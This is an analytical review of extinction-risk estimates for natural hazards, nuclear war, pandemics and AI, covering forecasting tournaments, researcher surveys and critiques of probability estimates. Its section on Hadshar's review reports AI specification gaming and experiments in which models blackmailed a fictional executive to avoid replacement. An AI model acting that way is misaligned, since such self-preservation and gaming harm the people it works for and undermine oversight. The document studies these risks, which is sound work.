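For natural hazards, researchers have an alternative to asking people. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rejected every constant extinction rate, *μ*, at which humanity's survival so far would be too improbable. If the record covers *t* years and the cut-off is a probability *L*, the highest rate that remains is

$$\mu_{\max} = \frac{\ln(1/L)}{t}.$$

With a cut-off of one in ten and the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, this is 2.3 divided by 2 million, or about one in 870,000 a year. Other choices give very different answers:

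| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual bound, cut-off 1 in 10 | Annual bound, cut-off 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Emergence of *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

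Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes only the figure of one in 870,000. That figure is based on the longest record and the weaker standard of proof, and it is about sixty times lower than the bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call almost guaranteed.

Using the genus at all is also a problem, because *Homo* survives as long as any one of its species does, and all but one have died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. At a constant risk, these figures imply annual extinction rates of about one in 890,000 and one in 1.4 million. A high estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is above one in 870,000. One in 870,000 therefore seems reasonable as a rough estimate for a species like ours, but it is not a safe upper limit. The bounds based on 200,000 years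 are much safer.

People can easily treat upper bounds as estimates when they repeat them. Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 per century for all natural hazards is about one in a million a year, slightly below the lowest upper bound in a paper he co-wrote. Ó hÉigeartaigh lists 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁸ as probabilities of catastrophe at the Brookhaven collider, although physicists had published them as upper limits.

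### The problem of observer selection

The selection effect that weakened the collider arguments applies here too. If a species always needs a very long time to produce scientists, those scientists will find a long record of survival however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the step from early humans to observers in four ways to test how much this effect could distort their result.

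The distortion is small in the simplest model, in which the step happens by chance with the same probability each year. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the 200,000-year bound with the one-in-ten cut-off rises only from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. In a dangerous world, the few species that become observers do so early, because the slow ones die out first. If the extinction risk were one in 1,000 a year and the step normally took a million years, the survivors would typically find a record of only about a thousand years, whereas the human record is at least 200,000 years long.

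The distortion is severe only if science cannot arise early. In the most extreme model, it takes exactly *τ* years, and the likelihood of an extinction rate becomes

$$e^{-\mu(t-\tau)}.$$

If *τ* is 200,000 years, the exponent is zero for every *μ*, so the record provides no information at all.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed schedule implausible. A species facing an extinction risk of one in 10,000 a year would have about a one in 485 million chance ($e^{-20}$) of lasting 200,000 years, though they give the figure as one in 200 million. The record would be misleading only if an early start to science were even less likely than that. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Art is not science, but differences this large make a fixed schedule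 hard to believe. Their answer to the selection problem seems convincing.

### Baum on the fragility of civilisation

In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) accepted that unsurvivable natural hazards must be very rare, but thought that the survival of early humans provides little information about modern civilisation, because people now depend on systems their ancestors did not have.

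Solar storms are his clearest example. A moderate storm would not have harmed foragers, but one in 1859 disrupted the telegraph, and one today could damage power grids and satellites. Estimates of how often storms of that size occur range from once a century to once every 500 years. There is evidence of more extreme storms in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE.

Other natural hazards can also do damage in new ways. A pathogen that once killed an isolated group without leaving a trace could now spread by air travel. A fairly small eruption near Taiwan or the Strait of Malacca could disrupt much of the world's trade. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an incoming space object prompted some military reaction, and he worries that someone could mistake the explosion of such an object for a nuclear attack. The only hazard he found that human activity does not affect is the explosion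 of a nearby star, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

The objection is strongest for the collapse of civilisation. If modern global civilisation is about 200 years old and has never collapsed, the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used for events that have not yet happened gives an upper limit of 3/200, or 1.5% a year. This is about 13,000 times higher than the limit of one in 870,000 for extinction. But Baum gave no probability of collapse, and claimed only that some natural risks may be large.

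Humanity's survival so far is still strong evidence against a high natural risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had limited their bounds to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. They also calculated that for a natural disease to have a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions would need to have made it at least 14 times as dangerous, or 870 times on the lowest bound. Travel and crowding increase the danger, but medicine and a population of billions spread across every inhabited continent reduce it.

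### Asteroids and volcanoes

Good data has lowered the estimated risk from large asteroids. Asteroids at least a kilometre wide hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or a chance of one in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have now found about 95% of them and know of none on a collision course. The undiscovered 5% would imply a chance of about one in 100,000 per century. Ó hÉigeartaigh, citing Ord, gives one in 120,000 for the coming century.

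Few of these impacts would threaten extinction. Some scholars think groups of humans would survive even an asteroid about ten kilometres wide, the size of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs. Ord estimates the existential risk from asteroids at 0.0001% a century, close to the 0.00013% in Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report.

Estimates of the existential risk from supervolcanoes differ by a factor of more than 300, from Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.00003% to Ord's 0.01%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite two estimates of how often eruptions of at least a thousand cubic kilometres occur, one every 17,000 years and one every 1.1 million. The severity of such eruptions is also in doubt. Researchers once thought that the Toba eruption in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, had nearly wiped out humanity, but archaeologists have since found that communities in South Africa thrived through it.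 According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, volcanologists remain sceptical that a single eruption could kill everyone. Ord's estimate looks too high on this evidence, at least for extinction.

### Climate change

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update on how the risks had changed since his book, Ord split climate risk into three questions: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. He found good news on the first two.

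Many of the most alarming forecasts assumed the highest of four standard emissions pathways, but the world is now heading for a path between the lowest two. Scientists have also narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, roughly the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. For about forty years, the likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance of a higher value. The IPCC now gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a 95% chance of a value below 5°C. Ord concluded that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, since most of it comes from extreme warming.

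This is probably right, but it does not show how low the risk has fallen, because climate models do not estimate whether humanity would survive. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction very low, while Kemp and colleagues call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". These positions are compatible because researchers have studied extreme warming too little to distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000.

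Some extreme outcomes also remain possible. In one model, low-lying clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, more than four times the pre-industrial level, and their loss adds another 8°C of warming. Lower emissions make this less likely as well.

Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 for other environmental damage has even less evidence behind it. Ó hÉigeartaigh found no plausible direct route from pollution, soil erosion or resource depletion to extinction. He cites a review in which Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza argued that civilisation would survive biodiversity loss unless it reached an unlikely level such as 90%. Ord's case rests mainly on threats that nobody has identified yet. The possibility of such threats may justify research, but it is a poor basis for giving the hazard the same probability as nuclear war.

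### Natural and engineered pandemics

The long record of natural pandemics suggests that disease can kill a large part of a population without wiping it out. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people. One study estimates that epidemics after European contact killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Citing Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh considers a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction. He adds, more importantly, that he knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for this to happen.

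For engineered pathogens, he writes that robust likelihoods are not possible. He sets Millett and Snyder-Beattie's verdict that extinction is extremely unlikely beside Ord's one in 30, and does not choose between them. The published numbers are no help in choosing:

| Source | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 3.3% |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 2% |
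| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or permanent ruin within a century | 0.01% |
| Fodor, 2020 | Extinction within a century | 0.0002% |

Aird's database has 0.0001% for Pamlin and Armstrong, a hundredth of the figure in Rowe and Beard's catalogue. The entry directly above it has the same number for natural pandemics, so this is probably a copying error, which someone using only the database could not notice.

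Researchers have made more progress on how an engineered pandemic might cause harm. Ó hÉigeartaigh summarises two scenarios from a 2023 paper. In the "wildfire" scenario, a disease spreads so fast that supplies of food, water and power fail. In the "stealth" scenario, it infects most of humanity before anyone has symptoms. In 2024, a group of prominent biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", artificial organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. They thought such bacteria could probably evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. The group worked through a mechanism to reach a clear recommendation, which is more useful to a regulator than another guess between 0.0002% and 3%.

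Ord's own update on pandemics is mixed. Several vaccines against COVID-19 were ready within a year, though experts had expected it to take at least two, and new sequencing methods could detect an unknown pathogen early. But governments spent disappointingly little on defence against future pandemics, and AI may help more people to make dangerous pathogens. Ord did not give a new probability.

### Nuclear war

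Ord's figure for nuclear war is easier to examine because he split it in two. He gave a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war within a century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential:

$$0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001.$$

Pamlin and Armstrong also started from 5%, for a war that could set off a collapse, but their figures imply that only one such war in 1,000 would have the worst outcome. That lower chance accounts for the entire twentyfold difference. The climate scientist Luke Oman gave an even lower chance, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, that a war putting 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere would leave no survivors. His estimate covers only extinction, while Ord's 2% also includes a permanent collapse.

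In 2024, Ord wrote that there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. The 2% is therefore best read as an allowance for unknown mechanisms. Some allowance seems sensible, as Ord and his co-authors had argued for particle colliders, but no evidence favours 2% over 0.2%.

Models of the immediate effects of a nuclear war disagree. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that soot and crop failure could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Jon Reisner and colleagues predicted less soot and a milder effect on the climate. Better research on fires and smoke could settle much of this disagreement. Even under the higher estimate, billions of people would survive, and Ó hÉigeartaigh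 concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave humanity much less able to cope with other threats.

Estimates of the chance that a nuclear war starts still rely on opinion and a short history, as Hellman's calculation did. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a rough calculation to suggest that human-made risks exceed natural ones. They took the lower end of Kennedy's odds of war in 1962, one in three, and assumed that 0.1% of nuclear wars end in extinction. This gives a one in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, more than four times their most conservative upper bound for natural risks. They admit that the estimate for human-made risks is far more speculative.

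Baum discusses a formula that shows another problem with such comparisons. It estimates the annual probability of an event that has never happened as one divided by three times the number of years observed. This gives about two in a million for natural extinction and 0.4% for nuclear weapons, which were 77 years old when he wrote. Because the formula depends only on the number of years observed, it would also give 0.4% for a harmless invention from 1945.

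The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), requested by Congress, discusses the strengths and weaknesses of different methods but gives no probability of nuclear war. Analysts can judge whether the risk is rising or falling more easily than they can judge its level. Ord thought it had risen since his book because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the likely end of the last major US–Russian arms treaty in 2026, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace.

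### Data, models and opinion

The US government also commissioned an assessment of several hazards together, which RAND (2024) carried out for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It gives likelihoods and consequences only "where feasible", together with the uncertainties and the probable change over the next decade. It found that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising, while the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay constant. It also treated the quality of the evidence as a guide to how governments should manage each risk, which lets officials act on a hazard that has no reliable estimate. This is close to what Rowe and Beard had wanted.

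Congress chose the six hazards and did not include solar storms, although a severe one might well fit the law's definition of a threat. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, that definition includes anything that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure".

The kind of evidence differs between hazards, and also between the steps of each estimate:

| Hazard | How likely the event is | What it would do | Whether humanity would die out or never recover |
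|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Data | Models | Mostly opinion |
| Supervolcanoes | Sparse data | Models and traces of past eruptions | Mostly opinion |
| Natural pandemics | Data | Data from past outbreaks | Survival record, then opinion |
| Climate change | Emissions data and models | Models | Opinion |
| Nuclear war | Opinion and a few crises | Conflicting models | Opinion |
| Engineered pandemics | Opinion and some accident records | Scenarios | Opinion |

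The survival record is the only substantial body of data for the last column. It applies to natural extinction, not to permanent collapse.

Most of these estimates also treat each hazard separately, although Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks several of them could more realistically cause extinction in combination with others. He gives the example of a world too damaged by nuclear war to deflect an asteroid. This particular combination seems to add very little risk, because the chance of a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting during a fifty-year recovery would be about one in 240,000. Pandemics are a much more serious concern. Baum cites an estimate of 1.6% a year for one that kills at least 0.1% of the world's population. At that rate, the chance of one within twenty years of a war would be 28%, even if the war did nothing to help disease spread.

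## Estimates of extinction risk from AI under the same tests, 2022 to 2026

Every AI estimate that Beard, Rowe and Fox had collected relied on opinion, and they recommended structured elicitation as a way to improve such estimates. Since then, thousands of AI researchers and forecasters have given probabilities for extinction or something close to it. These are still opinions, but some organisers now choose their respondents more carefully, pay for accuracy or ask for written reasons. Some of the respondents' short-range forecasts can also now be checked against what happened.

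### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about 2100. The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. Superforecasters and specialists then discussed their answers in separate teams, before the organisers mixed the two groups in the third stage. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments before its members gave their final forecasts.

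The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, used reciprocal scoring for later dates, and offered prizes for good written reasons. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Neither definition covers a future in which billions of people survive but have permanently lost control to machines. These were the median answers for 2100:

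| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI rows show only the AI specialists' estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the two groups were more percentage points apart on AI than on any other hazard, and that months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Karger and colleagues would have expected careful Bayesians to move towards each other. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because they wouldn't face embarrassment over a forecast for 2100. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This fits the explanation, but it also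 fits a sincere belief that the danger starts only when AI is much more capable. The format can't have helped either, since one participant recalled waiting more than a week for most replies and having forgotten the subject by then.

The specialists were not a representative sample. The organisers had advertised on the EA Forum, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, and asked applicants for their initial views on existential risk. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to worry about AI. About half of the specialists dropped out. The briefing for the question on AI extinction listed seven earlier forecasts, of which four were 5% and none was above 10%. The specialists' median of 3% may partly reflect those forecasts.

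Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers, which is what reciprocal scoring rewards, gave lower estimates for every hazard. Among the AI specialists, the best fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, a quarter of the group's median. This pattern may not reflect better judgment. The superforecasters scored better only because they predicted other superforecasters well, and they are a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

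Evidence that question wording affects the estimates is harder to dismiss. In a separate survey of the public, the median chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute, replying to comments on its announcement, thought that superforecasters and specialists would be less affected. That is plausible, but the public's two medians differed by a factor of 750,000, so even a much smaller effect could matter.

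### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall. They differed on AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, includes the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

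| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are far from independent, because the same advances in language models drove all of them. If they count as a single surprise, they are only two to four times as likely under the specialists' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65.

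The superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, and were right about AI but wrong about climate technology. Perhaps people who work on a technology generally expect it to have larger effects, good or bad. If so, this may explain some of the gap between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk.

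Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public but did not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. Their accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on any of the long-run risks. The institute concluded that short-range accuracy is little help in deciding whose long-range estimates to believe.

In April and May 2023 it had already brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to look for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers expected the answer to close the roughly 20-point gap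 by about one percentage point. A good part of the disagreement was about timing, because the two groups were much closer on the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had far more participants but took much less of their time. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Depending on how the question was worded, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5% or 10%, and between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

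The highest figures came from a question about extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%. Other researchers answered the same question without the reference to control, and their median was 5%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the outcome can't be more probable through loss of control than through all causes combined. Different people answered the two versions, so individual respondents were not necessarily inconsistent, but as a group they gave the narrower event twice the probability of the broader one. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned of this kind of effect in 2008.

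Timelines shifted even more with the wording. The median researcher expected an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance that they could take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so most of that 69-year difference must come from how the researchers think about the two descriptions. Their answers about extinction, a subject most of them study much less, are unlikely to be more stable.

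In other respects the survey was well run. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of its questions matched those from 2016 and 2022, so readers can follow changes over time. About 15% of the people invited took part. The organisers paid participants and revealed little in advance about the content, which makes it less likely that only worried researchers replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that critics underrate the survey because they misunderstand its method. The news coverage was worse. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines all said, in some form, that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Such headlines present the median of widely varying answers as a shared belief and leave out that the questions also covered outcomes short of extinction.

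Results from newer surveys depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security, most of them prominent in AI safety, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is five times the usual median among researchers who publish on AI, but the people at the summit had mostly chosen their careers because they thought the risk was high. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This policy preference doesn't reveal how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably want a slowdown, and someone who puts it at 20% might oppose one because they expect a less careful country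 to take the lead.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore all of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept, so a forecast has to come with good reasons. They consider three ways to arrive at a forecast.

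The inductive method estimates a risk from similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. No past event is similar enough to extinction by AI, so the estimate depends largely on which comparison the analyst chooses. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend fitted to the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably suggest a tiny risk, but it would describe present AI, not the future systems that people worry about.

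The deductive route derives the probability from a model of how the system works. This succeeds with asteroids because the physics of orbits is well understood. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt for AI in 2021. He multiplied six probabilities for the period up to 2070, each assuming the ones before it:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%.$$

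Carlsmith's six numbers are the chances that people can build sufficiently capable and strategic AI systems, that they have strong incentives to do so, that safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, that some of these systems seek power in harmful ways, that humanity loses all power as a result, and that this loss is an existential catastrophe. He explained every step at length, which makes this one of the most transparent AI estimates, but all six numbers are his own judgment. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

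Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that multiplying single best guesses hides how uncertain each one is, and estimated the risk at about 1.6%. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 5% or 95%. The average risk is 12.5%, but there is a seven in eight chance that the true risk is below 5%. The average is high only because of the one case in eight where the risk is 86%. Bates concludes that the average is misleading. It describes the typical case badly, but a government deciding how much to spend should care about it, because the government would be paying to prevent the rare bad case.

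With the first two methods ruled out, only subjective judgment remains. Narayanan and Kapoor call presenting such judgments as numbers "pseudo-quantification". They argue that forecasters can't build up a useful track record on such events, and they point to the spread of estimates in the 2022 tournament, where the specialist at the 75th percentile gave a probability at least a hundred times that of the superforecaster at the 25th.

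Their account of the evidence seems right. Their conclusion about policy is more doubtful, because a government that ignores the numbers still has to decide what to do. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that stating beliefs as probabilities helps even with unique events. Hickman, a co-author of the tournament paper who worked at Metaculus, sees forecasts as a complement to scenarios and qualitative predictions, and as a way to hold people accountable for their expectations about AI progress. Accountability is a good argument for forecasting next year's systems, but it doesn't support forecasts of extinction.

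A stronger reply is that some decisions would be the same across a wide range of risk estimates. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. Counting only people alive today, it would save about 25 million lives on average under the specialists' estimate of 3%, and about 3 million under the superforecasters' 0.38%. A rule of moderate cost is worth having either way, and the difference matters only for very expensive measures. But if the risk were one in 15 million, as in the public's answer when asked for odds, the same rule would save about 55 lives. The reply therefore works only if the true risk is not far below 0.38%, which nobody has shown.

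Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense whatever the risk is, even if it is negligible. This is good advice where such policies exist. But they also argue that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. That claim is itself a forecast about an unprecedented technology, and it needs the kind of support they find missing from other forecasts.

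Lohn (2026) takes a middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepting that expert judgment may be the best evidence available but pointing out that analysts don't have to ask for it as a single probability. They could well use Tonn and Stiefel's lower and upper probabilities instead. An expert with little evidence could then answer "between 0.1% and 30%". A government would find that range less convenient than a figure of 5%, but could trust it more.

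### Hadshar's review of the evidence

Rose Hadshar's 2023 paper, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, examined one route to disaster, in which AI systems acquire goals their makers did not intend and seek power to achieve them. She reviewed the evidence for each part of that route from experiments, conceptual arguments and experts, but did not give her own estimate of the risk.

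Hadshar found strong experimental evidence of specification gaming, where a system satisfies the literal terms of its task in a way its designers did not want, for example by exploiting a bug to score points in a game. She also found some demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. The conceptual case for power-seeking was strong, because money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue them. But in 2023 there were no public examples of an AI system seeking power in this way. She concluded that nobody could be very confident either that the risk was large or that it was absent, and that being unable to rule it out was cause for serious concern.

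This meets several of the objections to probabilities. A critic can dispute the evidence on one part of the route without guessing how it affected a total, and new results can easily be added to the part they concern. Her remark about missing examples already needs updating. In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The setting was artificial, so this is weaker evidence than a case in ordinary use, but it is direct evidence for the part of the argument that had the least support.

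A government can't use the review to weigh AI against pandemics, because "concerning but inconclusive" is compatible with a risk of 0.1% and with one of 20%. The review also covers only one route and leaves out the deliberate use of AI to cause a disaster. Still, Hadshar's findings seem more useful than any of the medians for deciding which experiments to fund.

### Forecasting records on AI progress

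Since 2022, AI has produced an unusual amount of feedback for forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Many came from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up to follow AI, with experts, superforecasters and members of the public:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
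| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers in December 2024: a famous unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2054 | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

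Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who writes regularly about the approach of very powerful AI, chose which forecasts to include, but the tournament's resolved questions rank superforecasters and experts in the same order. The errors are also strongly correlated, since someone who misjudged a single trend would have gotten nearly every row of the table wrong. The record is therefore weaker evidence of general forecasting skill than its length suggests.

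The superforecasters' errors about AI progress don't imply that they are also wrong about extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace all human labour, or to transform the world as profoundly, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Rapid progress is therefore a reason for superforecasters to move towards 1%, more than four times their original estimate, but not beyond it. The remaining disagreement, 1% against 6%, is about what very capable AI would do and how people would respond, and benchmark scores provide hardly any evidence about either.

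Todd's own results suggest the same. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, even though AI systems became far more capable than they had predicted. Predicting AI's effects on the world is evidently a separate problem from predicting its capabilities. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its technical predictions held up well, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. An extinction forecast needs both kinds of prediction, since governments and companies would be reacting throughout.

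A good record on capabilities can make the rest of a forecast seem better supported than it is. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the first year of the AI 2027 scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo, who did the grading, had helped write. They found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they have since revised to about 75%. That is impressive for such a detailed and aggressive forecast. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone, and no result so far is evidence for or against that part.

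Software may soon make forecasts much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that researchers need to learn how their accuracy declines on unusual ones. An AI system could answer the same question about extinction worded a hundred ways, which would at least measure framing effects, but it would still have no resolved cases to learn from.

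### Hubinger's estimate of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he personally thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, and CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, reported the estimate.

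Hubinger's estimate has an unusually clear endpoint and period. Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI covers a hundred years and includes outcomes that people would survive, so Hubinger gave at least the same probability to a narrower event in a tenth of the time. In 2022, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%. Hubinger's figure is more than 300 times higher, for a period that ends 14 years earlier.

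Of Beard, Rowe and Fox's four criteria, a statement like this easily meets accessibility, because it takes almost no time to produce. Its rigour is more mixed. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news item, Hubinger said that present models carry little risk and that he worries about superintelligence arising through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He also said that Anthropic takes the danger seriously but has no solution for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on course to find one. These are relevant reasons from someone with inside knowledge, but they would support 3% or 40% about as well as 10%, and outsiders can't check much of what he knows. Beard and colleagues graded individual judgments in general as Low to Medium, which seems fair here.

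The estimate does badly on uncertainty. "More than 10%" is only a lower limit, compatible with both 11% and 90%, and it comes with no level of confidence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and called that "ridiculously high". Two experts who give the same threshold may still disagree, since one might privately think 12% and the other 60%. Ten per cent is also the figure that Ord made famous and the cut-off that Grace and colleagues reported, so it may have become the customary way to say "far too high".

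The number's utility depends on the audience. It worked as a warning because it reached people who would never read a review of specification gaming. It also carries weight because the person who gave it works for a company with commercial reasons to say otherwise, although people who choose a career in alignment are likely to rate the risk highly already. The number is much less useful to an official choosing between measures, because it does not show how far a slowdown or better monitoring would reduce the risk. Writing about Coxon's similar warning in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) said that a credible forecast should expose its assumptions and explain which observations would change it.

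An estimate of extinction risk from AI would be much more useful if it were split into the chance of superintelligence and the chance that it kills everyone. A 10% risk could mean an 80% chance of superintelligence within the decade and a 12.5% chance that it kills everyone, or a 12.5% chance of superintelligence and an 80% chance that it kills everyone. In the first case, most of the chance of survival depends on making superintelligence safe, and in the second on not building it. A record like Todd's could help test the chance of superintelligence within a few years, while the chance that it kills everyone would have to rest on the kind of evidence Hadshar reviewed.
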